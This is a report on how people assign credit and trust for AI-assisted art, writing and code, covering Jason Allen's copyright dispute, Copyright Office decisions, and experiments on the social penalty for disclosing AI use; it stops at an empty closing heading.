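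Messer's first experiment shows how audiences distinguish between stages of the creative process. All 278 participants saw the same landscape and read that the artist had painted it in oils. Some read that she had thought of the idea herself, others that she had brainstormed it with a chatbot. Some read that she had designed the layout from imagination, others that an AI tool had offered several compositions for her to arrange.

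| Idea | Layout | Authenticity of the painting | Liking (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 5.53 | 7.90 |
| With AI | Artist | 4.08 | 7.40 |
| Artist | With AI | 3.52 | 6.35 |
| With AI | With AI | 2.87 | 7.01 |

These figures count against the LeWitt defence. If the concept mattered most, a painting from the artist's own idea should have kept most of its authenticity when AI helped with the layout. Instead, it scored lower than a painting whose idea came from a chat with AI but whose layout was the artist's own. However, the figures cover a single landscape, and landscape painters express themselves mostly through composition. People might answer differently about a work that depends on its concept.

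Messer's second experiment, with 116 people, gives the defence more support. Some participants read about an artist who typed prompts into a commercial image generator, and others about one who had trained the AI on a selection of his own paintings. Participants thought the second artist's work deserved more recognition and was more truly art. Some real artists, including David Young, also train models on their own images. The result may mean that audiences accept intention expressed through AI once they can see what the artist contributed. But training an AI on one's own paintings also avoids taking anyone else's, so people whose only objection was about consent would favour the second artist too.

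## How much must a person contribute to get the credit, and how can they show it?

In 2022 Jason Allen won the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. He reported trying 624 prompts before he got the effect he wanted. When people learned how he had made it, Twitter "exploded in outrage", according to Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* (2023). Allen then tried to register the picture's copyright, so a government agency had to decide how much of it was his.

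### Allen against the Copyright Office

Allen's application named him as the only author and did not mention AI. But the US Copyright Office had seen the news coverage, and an examiner asked for his prompts. Allen refused to share them and described only the kinds of things they covered, such as subject, tone, colours, composition and style. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he worked. It is one side's court filing, but it draws on his own letters.

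Each prompt gave Allen a grid of four pictures. He chose one, had Midjourney generate four variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then enlarged it, fixed flaws and details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again. The examiner agreed that the retouching had added new creative authorship and offered to consider registering that part if Allen excluded what Midjourney had made, but he declined.

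The Office refused to register the picture in December 2022 and in 2023 turned down two requests to reconsider, according to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. Allen sued in September 2024, and both sides later asked the judge to decide without a trial. They finished filing their arguments in early 2026, and the case was still before the court in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

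Allen argues in his motion that his picture is plainly original because it "literally won a state art competition" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work*, 2025). The Office replies that it never called the picture uncreative and does not consider artistic merit. It also treats the 624 prompts as irrelevant, because American copyright law does not reward labour. A collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts has put in some effort, but the artist is still the author. On this view, a person must have determined what the work looks like to get the legal credit, however good the work is and however much effort went into it.

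The U.S. Copyright Office treats the number of prompts as evidence against Allen, arguing that if he had controlled the picture, he would not have needed hundreds of attempts to get an acceptable one. Its filing also cites an older case in which a woman told a team of programmers what a piece of software should do and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code and knew no programming language, and the court held that she was not an author. Someone who vibe codes a note-taking program is in much the same position, except that a machine writes the code.

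Allen's best reply is that the Copyright Office holds photographers to a lower standard. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) summarises his argument that they get copyright even when chance plays a large part in the result. A photographer at a football match may take 600 pictures and print one. She doesn't tell the players where to stand, but she chooses the angle, the framing and the moment. The Supreme Court accepted photographs as copyrightable in a nineteenth-century case where the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and the light. Allen may have made comparable choices in his prompts, but he kept them private, so nobody can compare them with the picture to see how much of it they determined.

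The ruling may also have little bearing on newer tools. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. He could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again. Image models released since early 2025 let people change one part of a picture by asking in plain English. Someone who moves a chandelier, recolours a dress and then removes a figure is making choices that a viewer can see in the result, so the comparison with a collector is much weaker.

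### Prompts, selection and arrangement

The U.S. Copyright Office had set out its general position a year earlier in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. A person does not lose copyright by using AI as an assisting tool, but purely AI-generated material gets none. Cases in between depend on their facts. According to IP & Media Law Updates, the Office considers prompts alone insufficient because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". People can still own what they add to the output and the way they select and arrange it.

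The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) describes how the Office has decided individual applications.

| Work | What the person did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel | Wrote the text and arranged pictures from Midjourney | Protection for the text and the arrangement, but not the pictures |
| *AI Machinations*, a novel | Prompted ChatGPT and edited its text | Protection for selecting and arranging the text, but not for the text |
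| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Prompted at least 624 times, chose a picture and retouched it | Refused, after Allen declined to limit his claim |
| *Suryast*, a picture | Took a photograph and had an app repaint it in the style of a Van Gogh | Refused |
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture | Claimed no creative part | Refused |

The amount a person contributed does not explain these outcomes very well. Ankit Sahni supplied a whole photograph for *Suryast*, but the Office refused to register the work because it could not separate his part from the app's. Elisa Shupe's lawyer said Shupe had adjusted almost every line of her novel, but her registration covers only how she selected and arranged the text. It protects her against someone copying the book as it stands, but probably not against someone reordering it. The Office protects contributions it can identify and describe, which suits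 a graphic novel with separate words and pictures better than a photograph that software has repainted.

Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates suggests his case may be stronger than Allen's, because his own photograph is still visible in the result and it isn't clear what he would have to exclude. Even if he or Allen wins, the judge may only tell the Office to look at the facts again.

Despite these refusals, the Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI. In the simplest case, where Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole author of *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an appeals court held in 2025 that an author must be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The Beijing Internet Court was more permissive, holding in 2023 that a person who made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion owned the copyright in it.

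An American copyright dispute may test how little a person can contribute and still own the result. It concerns Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden drum with a face, human arms and a baseball bat, which is one of the best-known characters in Italian brainrot, a family of AI-generated memes popular with children. A young Indonesian, Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, made the character in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). The company behind a hit game that uses the character says that nobody owns it. A lawyer for the firm representing the creator answers that a drawing made in 30 seconds can have copyright, so speed should not matter. He is right, but by the same reasoning Allen's 624 prompts do not strengthen Allen's claim. Copyright depends on whether writing a prompt can count as authorship, as drawing with a pencil does.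 The law professor Mark McKenna told the reporters that he had no specific prediction of "how many prompts it's going to take".

Copyright is a right to stop other people from copying, so it is only a rough guide to who deserves praise. Allen has a stronger claim to credit under Irvin's theory of authorship, for example, because he was responsible for what the picture was meant to be and for presenting it as finished.

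### How observers divide the credit

Ordinary observers do not apply a fixed rule when assigning credit, and how the AI is described can change their judgment. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait, for about $432,000. The French collective Obvious had presented it for sale but had relied on code by another artist, Robbie Barrat, and people argued about who deserved the credit. Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan used the sale as the starting point for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020).

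Participants differed in how humanlike they thought AI was, and those who saw it as more humanlike held it more responsible for the work. The researchers then described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Those told it was an agent gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system, even though the artist's contribution was the same.

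An artist who wants credit therefore has a reason to call the AI a tool, while one who wants publicity may be tempted to call it a collaborator. When a Columbia researcher began exhibiting machine-made works in 2016, visitors found them cool but not very creative if he gave the machine more of the credit, and seemed to respond better if he took more of it himself, his colleague Blaine Horton told Nautilus. This is only an anecdote, but it agrees with the experiment. It also suggests that the Columbia team's participants might have credited the artist with a larger share of the joint painting if the label had made the AI sound less independent.

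For *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing tasks shared with a partner. How much credit respondents gave the partner depended on what kind of contribution it made, how much it contributed and who took the initiative. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* found that whether the writing was academic, professional or technical did not significantly predict how much authorship people credited to AI.

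Respondents also gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for the same contribution, perhaps because they thought credit is useful only to somebody who can build a reputation or get paid. But the person using the AI does not automatically get the credit that the AI loses. If an AI drafts half of an essay, a reader may credit the writer with only the other half. The reader may credit nobody with the AI's half, or may think some of that credit belongs to the people whose writing trained the AI.

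Using AI can affect blame as well as credit. Legal researchers asked participants to judge the same works of art, which arguably infringed somebody's copyright. They told some participants that a company had hired a human designer to produce the works, and others that it had used a generative AI system. Participants who thought AI had made the works were more likely to recommend a lawsuit, to find the works substantially similar to the original, and to rule that they infringed.

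Some of this is reasonable. People know that image generators learn from existing pictures, so they may think an AI is more likely to have copied, and infringement requires copying. But that does not explain why the works looked more similar to the original, since participants compared the same pictures in both cases. The researchers argued only that companies that use AI may face a higher legal risk, not that this bias is wrong. A company could also get less praise when an AI design succeeds and more blame when it resembles somebody else's.

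### Ghostwriters who get no mention

People do not always claim credit in line with how much they feel they contributed. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), by Draxler and colleagues, reports two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced short personal texts with AI. Participants did not feel that they owned the AI's text, but they generally did not name the AI as its author when they published it. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. According to the summary in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, writers were also less likely to acknowledge an AI's contribution than a human collaborator's.

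Putting your name on AI-written text without mentioning the AI isn't necessarily dishonest. A person who signs a birthday card with a printed verse isn't claiming to have written the verse, and most people don't list their software on a postcard. But readers who assume that the person named on a text wrote it will still be mistaken.

### When people think AI use should be disclosed

Fang, Wen and Lee investigated how far readers and writers disagree about this in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*. Each of 727 Americans read one short scenario, either as the reader of a text or as its writer, and said whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. The scenarios covered texts for evaluating somebody, such as cover letters, as well as texts for teaching and for entertainment. They also varied four facts about the writing:

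- whether the writer could have produced something comparable without AI;
- how much effort the writer put in;
- whether the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it;
- whether the AI's words went into the final text more or less unchanged.

The researchers reported the results as changes in odds. As an example, suppose 50% of people would think disclosure necessary when a given fact is not true of the text. Under the model, these are the shares who would think it necessary when the fact is true.

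| Fact about the writing | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer could have done it without AI | 32% | 42% |
| The writer put in a lot of effort | 49% | 44% |
| The writer steered the AI towards a clear plan | 22% | 58% |
| The AI's words went in nearly unchanged | 72% | 69% |

Effort made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected people to treat a hard-working writer as more of an author and so to care less about the AI. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but steering the AI clearly mattered more to readers. Readers seem to have judged much as the Copyright Office does, by who determined the content. Effort may still make a text more impressive without changing whether readers feel entitled to know about the AI.

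The purpose of the text did not make a significant difference either, although one might expect an employer reading a cover letter to insist on disclosure more than someone reading a story for fun. Every scenario included a statement that nobody had forbidden AI, which may have made the cover letters seem more innocent than they would in real life.

Readers and writers clearly disagreed only about whether steering the AI mattered. Readers cared much less about disclosure when the writer had steered the AI, while writers did not, and if anything leaned slightly the other way. Fang and colleagues report that writers had about 80% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary, but in their model that figure applies to writers who could not have managed without AI, made little effort, let the AI take the lead and used little of its wording directly. If the same writers had steered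 the AI, the gap would almost disappear. Readers therefore most want disclosure from writers who let the AI take over, but those writers see much less need for it than readers do.

Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may overestimate their own part in a good result, or may have stopped noticing AI because their writing software now includes it. Some publishers therefore rely on rules or incentives. The blogging platform Medium limits how widely undisclosed AI writing can spread and how much it can earn, and the fan fiction archive AO3 has a tag for stories made with generative AI.

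### Showing the work

Disclosure only tells an audience that somebody used AI. A person who wants credit for their own part has to show what they did. The obvious evidence is a record of the process, such as the video that the students in *Struggle Premium* preferred.

Seeing the process can change opinions even when no person is doing the work. In *Putting the Art in Artificial* (2018), Chamberlain, Mullin, Scheerlinck and Wagemans found a bias against computer-made art, but it reversed when people watched robots draw the pictures. The researchers suggest that viewers saw humanlike qualities in the robots. If so, a film of the process can show people who made which choices and also make the work more appealing by giving them someone or something to watch.

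The most direct record of a person's contribution to AI-assisted work is their list of prompts, and one proposal on Hacker News would require people to publish theirs. Prompts show whether the person asked for the details that other people admire. If the fisherman's forgiving look from the earlier example appears in the prompts, the artist wanted it before the AI produced it. If it doesn't, the artist may still have noticed it and kept the picture for that reason, but the prompts wouldn't show that. A short note on why they rejected the other pictures would be better evidence of taste, although anybody could write one afterwards.

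Sketches and drafts used to be good evidence of who made a work because only that person had them. In 2024 the developer Lvmin Zhang released Paints-Undo, a program that takes a finished picture and generates a plausible sequence of somebody drawing it, so a forger can now produce the early stages afterward. The Reddit moderators turned down Ben Moran's offer of layered files even in 2022, when such files were hard to fake. An honest illustrator who makes the same offer today has weaker evidence and probably a more suspicious audience.

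Some writing tools record which words a person typed and which they pasted, so a teacher can see a draft grow over several days. The teacher could use that record to catch a student who pasted in a whole essay, but not one who read it from a second screen and typed it out with a few pauses. The record would also make a student look dishonest if they wrote their own draft in another program and pasted it in.

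Answers to live questions are harder to fake than files. The note-taking program's developer could explain why it stores notes the way it does, or fix a bug while somebody watches. As with Willison's test, she could pass even if AI had typed every line, but a buyer should usually care more about her understanding than about who typed the code. Live questions take time, though, and nobody can interview everyone who posts on a forum with hundreds of new projects a day.

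### What "human-made" certificates can verify

Certificates are quick to check, because a reader only has to look for a logo. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and get permission to use the logo. The Guild can act against anyone who misuses its trademark, but it does not watch authors write. The mark is therefore mainly evidence that a named person has made a promise and could be embarrassed if it turned out to be false.

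A writer with a career to protect has more to lose from a false promise than an anonymous seller with 40 new books a month, so the mark is probably more reliable on the writer's books. It is less reliable when cheats are harder to catch. Detection software would help only a little, because both people and software often mistake human work for AI work.

The C2PA technical standard lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record to a file, listing where the file came from and what the software did to it. If somebody alters the record, the signature no longer matches. The record can show that a photograph came from a particular camera or that an editor used a generative tool on it, but it can't rule out that the photographer pointed the camera at a screen. A missing record proves nothing, since most genuine files still lack one, either because their makers' tools don't support it or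 because a website removed it.

All these schemes also need a definition of "human-made", which will put makers who used AI for part of the work on one side or the other. The code-hosting site Codeberg has tried to draw the line at projects that are mostly AI-written, but this requires a way to measure AI's share. If a writer brainstorms a plot with a chatbot and then writes every sentence, the text is human-written, but a reader who cares where the story came from may feel misled by the logo.

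### Thirty years of earlier work

An artist with a long record can also use it as evidence. In 2026 Paul Freeman spent ten weeks as Creative in Residence at Calgary's Central Library, which had asked for somebody who would use AI "ethically as a collaborative partner". In *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, Heer (2026) describes visiting him there in August after studying his portfolio.

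In the mid-1990s Freeman made collages on the glass of a photocopier. He divided each result into a grid, enlarged every square on the copier, and repeated this until the work was the size of a wall. The copier added strange marks, and he kept them. For the library he started with a small image, divided it into four and expanded each part step by step with an image generator, again keeping the oddities it produced. The part Heer saw was a surreal close-up of insects. Freeman adjusted it in Photoshop as they talked, using software he had told AI systems, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to write. He had never before opened a Terminal window, the text screen where programmers type commands.

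Heer concluded that the new work was "clearly from the same mind" as Freeman's previous thirty years of work. The older portfolio is good evidence because it predates image generators, so Freeman could not have produced it to support his claim. It shows that the method came from him rather than the AI, but not who is responsible for any particular insect. The Copyright Office would presumably set the portfolio aside and ask what Freeman had arranged or altered in the finished piece. Heer was also unusually well prepared as a viewer, and someone who walked past the screen without knowing the earlier work would have seen only AI-generated insects.

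Most of the opposition came before anyone had seen what Freeman would make. Nearly 3,000 people signed a petition to halt the programme until the library consulted local artists. One local artist called it a "slap in the face", and the mayor, whose city provides over 80% of the library's funding, called it a "terrible idea". People at a public discussion repeatedly raised artists' lack of consent to AI training, and there were also fears for artists' income. In a survey by the Association of Illustrators that Heer cites, 46% of respondents said they had lost work because a client used generative AI instead.

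Freeman's portfolio does not resolve these complaints, because few of them depend on whether the work is really his. Someone who thinks the tool is built on theft will object just as much when an artist uses it with great skill, and may object more when a public library pays for it. Heer, who was impressed by the work, calls such objections reasonable for anyone who believes the technology is fundamentally unethical.

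Most people also can't offer his kind of proof. A 20-year-old who starts with AI tools today has no photocopies from the 1990s, just as new workers on the freelancing site had no reputation score when their cover letters lost value. She could start keeping dated work now, but it would take years to become useful evidence, and AI could have made any piece in the collection.

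## Is a person judged worse for admitting AI use?

Makers usually have to admit that they used AI before they can show what they contributed to the work. The disclosure penalty is the drop in how other people judge them once someone discloses the AI use. It can appear even when opinions of the work stay the same. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire compared creators who had worked with an AI to those who had worked with another person. Across three experiments and a field survey, he found that people judged the creators who had used AI more harshly, with no reliable difference in how they rated the work.

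### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants trusted someone less for disclosing AI use. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using it 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

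Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. OBHDP, the journal that published the experiments, reports in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. News readers may be more forgiving. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of how much detail newspapers should give about their use of AI, found that some disclosures did not reduce trust, and about two thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures.

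Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people think the discloser is not behaving in an accepted way. Many people still expect a person to do the writing and thinking, so a worker who hands some of it to an AI seems to be breaking a rule, even if it is unwritten. If this is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes accepted. But the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports that participants who knew AI well and used it often also trusted disclosers less, and that a favourable view of technology reduced the effect only slightly.

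Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through a detector. A person who is found out has also kept quiet about something that others think they had a right to know, so this comparison reflects more than reactions to AI. People might react much the same way to a hidden ghostwriter.

### Lazy, or just well equipped?

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 participants to test whether people think less of a worker's ability and motivation if the worker uses AI. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

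In the first study, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected their managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

The second experiment showed that they were right to worry. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. Needing help does not fully explain the lower ratings, since employees who got help from another source were rated better.

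In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers knew their own pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate had done. Managers who never used AI tended to pick candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick the daily users. Both groups may have thought they were picking the better worker.

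In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. People who didn't use AI were more likely to see AI users as lazy, and this made them rate the candidates as a worse fit, especially for the manual task. For the digital task the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited than people who used tools such as Microsoft Office. The manual result is not very surprising, because AI skills are little help in writing by hand. The digital result is more useful because it shows that people can see AI use as a qualification when it obviously helps with the job.

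All of these evaluators judged strangers from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for a colleague with a long reputation for hard work.

### Apologies and encyclopedia entries

The experiments so far mostly compared some AI with none. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied both the amount of AI and the purpose of the text. They prepared 18 texts in Japanese, three for each of six purposes:

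- convincing somebody, as in a campaign speech or an apology;
- keeping in touch, as in a letter of thanks;
- reflecting, as in a diary entry;
- describing, as in an encyclopedia entry;
- exploring a question, as in a policy report;
- imagining, as in a passage from a novel.

Each of 261 participants read four texts, all written by the language model GPT-4o with light human correction, and rated each text's supposed author on 27 statements. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and highlighted those sentences. Participants then rated the same author again.

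The larger the AI's share, the more the author's ratings fell on all five qualities that the statements measured: trustworthiness, caring, competence, likability and how much the reader wanted to deal with the author in future.

The purpose of the text also mattered. Writers of friendly letters lost about half a point more per question in likability, on a seven-point scale, than writers of descriptive texts, and about a third of a point more in trustworthiness. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had produced just 10% of it.

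For competence the order was reversed, and people who wrote friendly letters lost about a third of a point less than people who wrote descriptive texts. The figures show only a smaller average loss, although Nakano and colleagues write that AI "boosted" the letter writers' perceived competence. One explanation is that AI use undermines whatever the text was supposed to show about its writer, which is mainly knowledge of the facts for an encyclopedia entry and care for a letter to a friend in hospital. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes a similar pattern, in which people criticised using AI for code or schedules far less than using it for social tasks.

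Participants also explained their ratings in writing. In 103 comments, they complained about a lack of effort or personal control, and 77 of those came from people who had been told that AI produced at least half of the text. In another 183 comments, they called the AI use appropriate or harmless, and 125 of those were about texts where AI's share was below half. Readers who considered themselves better at using or recognising AI were more tolerant.

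The design probably exaggerates the penalty. Participants rated the same author twice within minutes, and by the second rating they knew what the study was about, so they could easily guess that their answers were supposed to change. They also formed an opinion of the author before they heard about the AI, which is more like finding out later than like reading a disclosure at the top of the page.

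### Does a good reputation help?

Audiences might judge a famous artist less harshly for using AI, or the artist might have more reputation to lose. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested this with a short piece of music, supposedly from a video game soundtrack. Some participants read that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Some in each group also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

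Carnevale (2026) reports in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* that both Zimmer and the student composer lost reputation and seemed less competent when the description mentioned AI. Zimmer's name affected how participants divided the credit, because they assumed he had relied on AI less than the student had. This casts some doubt on Reif's suggestion that a reputation for hard work would protect people, although knowing a composer's name is very different from having worked with someone for ten years. FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026) also notes that Zimmer has said he would not use AI to compose, so participants who knew this may have been especially surprised.

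In a second experiment, all participants first read that an advertising employee was highly creative. In one version the employee used AI for creative work, and in another only for administrative tasks such as scheduling. Using AI for creative work harmed the employee's reputation, and using it only for administrative tasks did only slightly less harm. Automated scheduling seems unlikely to make someone's advertising ideas less original, so some participants may have disliked AI users in general or suspected that the employee used AI for more than scheduling.

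In a third version, the employee said they avoided AI because creativity should come from a person's own thoughts and experiences. This earned them no more respect than saying nothing. Yet some of Nakano's readers thought better of an author after learning that AI had written 0% of the text. The results may differ because Nakano's readers heard this from the researchers, whereas the advertising employee was praising their own working habits.

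*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants in the experiment gave up some of their own money to punish people who had used a language model, and punished heavier users more. They also punished people who claimed light use more harshly than people whose light use they could observe, apparently because the claim sounded like an excuse.

### Two experiments on code review

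Another programmer usually reviews new code before it goes into a shared project, so researchers can show many reviewers the same code and change only what they read about its author. Two teams have done this at large technology companies and got different results.

Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied a Chinese company that had installed an AI coding assistant on all its engineers' computers. They showed 1,026 engineers identical Python code, supposedly written by a man or a woman, with or without AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped.

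*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that reviewers rated the competence of a coder who used AI at 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 for one who did not. Their ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly. Reviewers who had not adopted the AI assistant themselves rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while those who had adopted it showed no significant difference. The harshest ratings came from men who had not adopted it, who rated a woman 1.79 points lower for using AI.

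Overall, women lost 0.83 points for using AI and men lost 0.41. That gap is less certain than the penalty itself. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven if the true penalty were the same for men and women. Men's 0.41-point drop is unlikely to be chance, although Gai told an interviewer for HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* that men's ratings stayed the same.

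Other evidence on gender is mixed. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which two groups of reviewers saw the same AI-assisted résumé, one under the name Emily and the other under James. Emily's reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether she could be trusted, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One explanation, from *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, is that observers may think members of a group use AI to cover up a weakness if a stereotype already portrays that group as less able. But in Reif's second experiment, which used 384 descriptions of employees, the penalty did not depend on the employee's gender, age or occupation.

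Acar and colleagues also report a larger penalty for older workers, but the code-review experiment, as Çıtak describes it, varied the author's gender and not their age. The age difference comes from a separate survey in which 919 engineers rated, out of 7, how strongly they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Engineers aged 32 and over averaged 1.96 and younger ones 1.77, so most people in both groups expected little or no penalty. Those who did expect one were less likely to use the assistant (33% compared with 61%).

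Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, ran their version at Microsoft in autumn 2025. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code. The supposed authors were two junior engineers (Level 1) and two senior engineers (Principal), and one in each pair had used AI.

| | Gai and colleagues | Butler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,026 engineers at a Chinese technology company | 447 engineers at Microsoft |
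| What varied besides AI use | The author's gender | The author's seniority |
| AI use among engineers | 41% in the company had tried its assistant | 97.8% of the reviewers used AI to write code |
| Effect of AI use on perceived competence | d = −0.31 | d = −0.07, not significant |

Butler and colleagues had enough reviews to detect a penalty as large as Gai's, and their results rule out one that large for engineers like these, at least with this form of disclosure. Each reviewer also saw both labels, which tends to enlarge label effects in studies of art. Reviewers did rate junior authors as less competent than senior ones (by 0.18 standard deviations), and they thought the same code was less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. But they were no less willing to recommend the junior authors for a job.

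### Why the two results may differ

The simplest explanation is that nearly all the Microsoft engineers used AI themselves. In Gai's study, the effect was −0.02 among adopters and −0.46 among non-adopters. If Microsoft's users and non-users reacted in the same way, the average there would be:

d = 0.978 × (−0.02) + 0.022 × (−0.46) = −0.03

This is close to the −0.07 that Butler and colleagues found. But nobody assigned engineers to use or avoid AI. Using it may make people more tolerant, or people who already looked down on it may have refused to try it.

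The disclosure at Microsoft was also easy to miss. It was a single sentence in the commit message, a programmer's short note describing a code change, whereas the author's job title stayed at the top of the screen next to a name and photograph. That could partly explain why rank mattered and AI use did not. At least some reviewers noticed the sentence, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-assisted code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But Butler and colleagues did not ask everyone whether they had seen it. If only half had, the effect among them would be about twice the average, or −0.14, which is still less than half of Gai's.

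Company culture may matter as well. The Microsoft engineers rated their comfort with colleagues and managers knowing that they generated code with AI at 6.17 out of 7. But encouragement from management doesn't guarantee acceptance. Gai's company had promoted its assistant for a year, and most engineers still had not used it. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have hesitated to criticise a colleague for using AI, because Microsoft sells AI coding tools and they had to email their answers to the study's coordinator.

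Butler and colleagues do not claim that their result refutes earlier work. They studied one American company, did not register their analysis in advance, and compared two ranks that are far apart. They kept the fictional authors' gender ambiguous, so they could not test whether women are judged more harshly than men for using AI. The reviewers also had no working relationship with these fictional authors.

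### Accepting a suggestion from an AI

A third experiment measured reviewers' decisions about code, not their opinions of its author. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues had 385 developers review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was labelled as human or AI, whether the surrounding code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was correct.

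In Singh's experiment, the label had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was harder to follow. This does not contradict Gai's result. Her reviewers rated the code about equally with and without AI and penalised only the person who had supposedly written it, while Singh's reviewers were not judging a colleague's competence.

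*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, the proposed changes that a project's maintainers review. Of these, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-authored requests less than human ones. If some doubt remained after the review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored request, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. These are reports of what people would do, and the survey always asked about human work first, which made the comparison obvious. It also asked about changes that an AI had largely produced, and respondents often worried that nobody was clearly responsible for them. At Microsoft, the message said only that AI had assisted, so a named engineer was still responsible for the code.

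### Admit it or keep quiet?

Someone who has used AI can accept a fairly certain small loss by saying so, or risk a larger one by staying silent. Suppose that admitting it costs 10 points of trust and being found out costs 25. If the chance of discovery is p, silence costs less on average when:

25 × p < 10, or p < 40%

The numbers are invented, but they show why concealment is tempting. People are poor at recognising AI work, so the chance of discovery on any one job may be well below 40%. But a freelancer with a 5% risk on each job has a 64% chance of being discovered at least once in 20 jobs, and on a site with public reviews all their later clients could read about it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that public reviews and platform scores also give freelancers a reason to hide AI use, because they fear that a client who knows will trust them less and rate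 the work lower.

The calculation also leaves out the interests of the person receiving the work. A client who wanted handmade work has lost something even if they never learn that AI was used, and a reader may want to know whether anybody checked the facts.

It isn't clear how many people hide their AI use. Carnevale cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of employees concealed their use of AI tools. In a 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian, nearly 80% of American office workers said they were entirely open about it with managers and colleagues. Habits may have changed in a year, but people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in a survey.

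Employers could make disclosure compulsory, as some open-source projects do. Gai advises against it, because workers who fear the penalty will either avoid AI or lie, and the fear is likely to be greatest in groups whose competence others already doubt. She would rather remove the label or make it desirable. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, interviewed alongside her, thought people should keep disclosing for now because there is so little general guidance. Schilke and Reimann suggest that if employers enforce a strict rule with AI detectors, the threat of exposure could make people obey it. But detectors make mistakes, so honest workers could be falsely accused.

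### Will the penalty fade?

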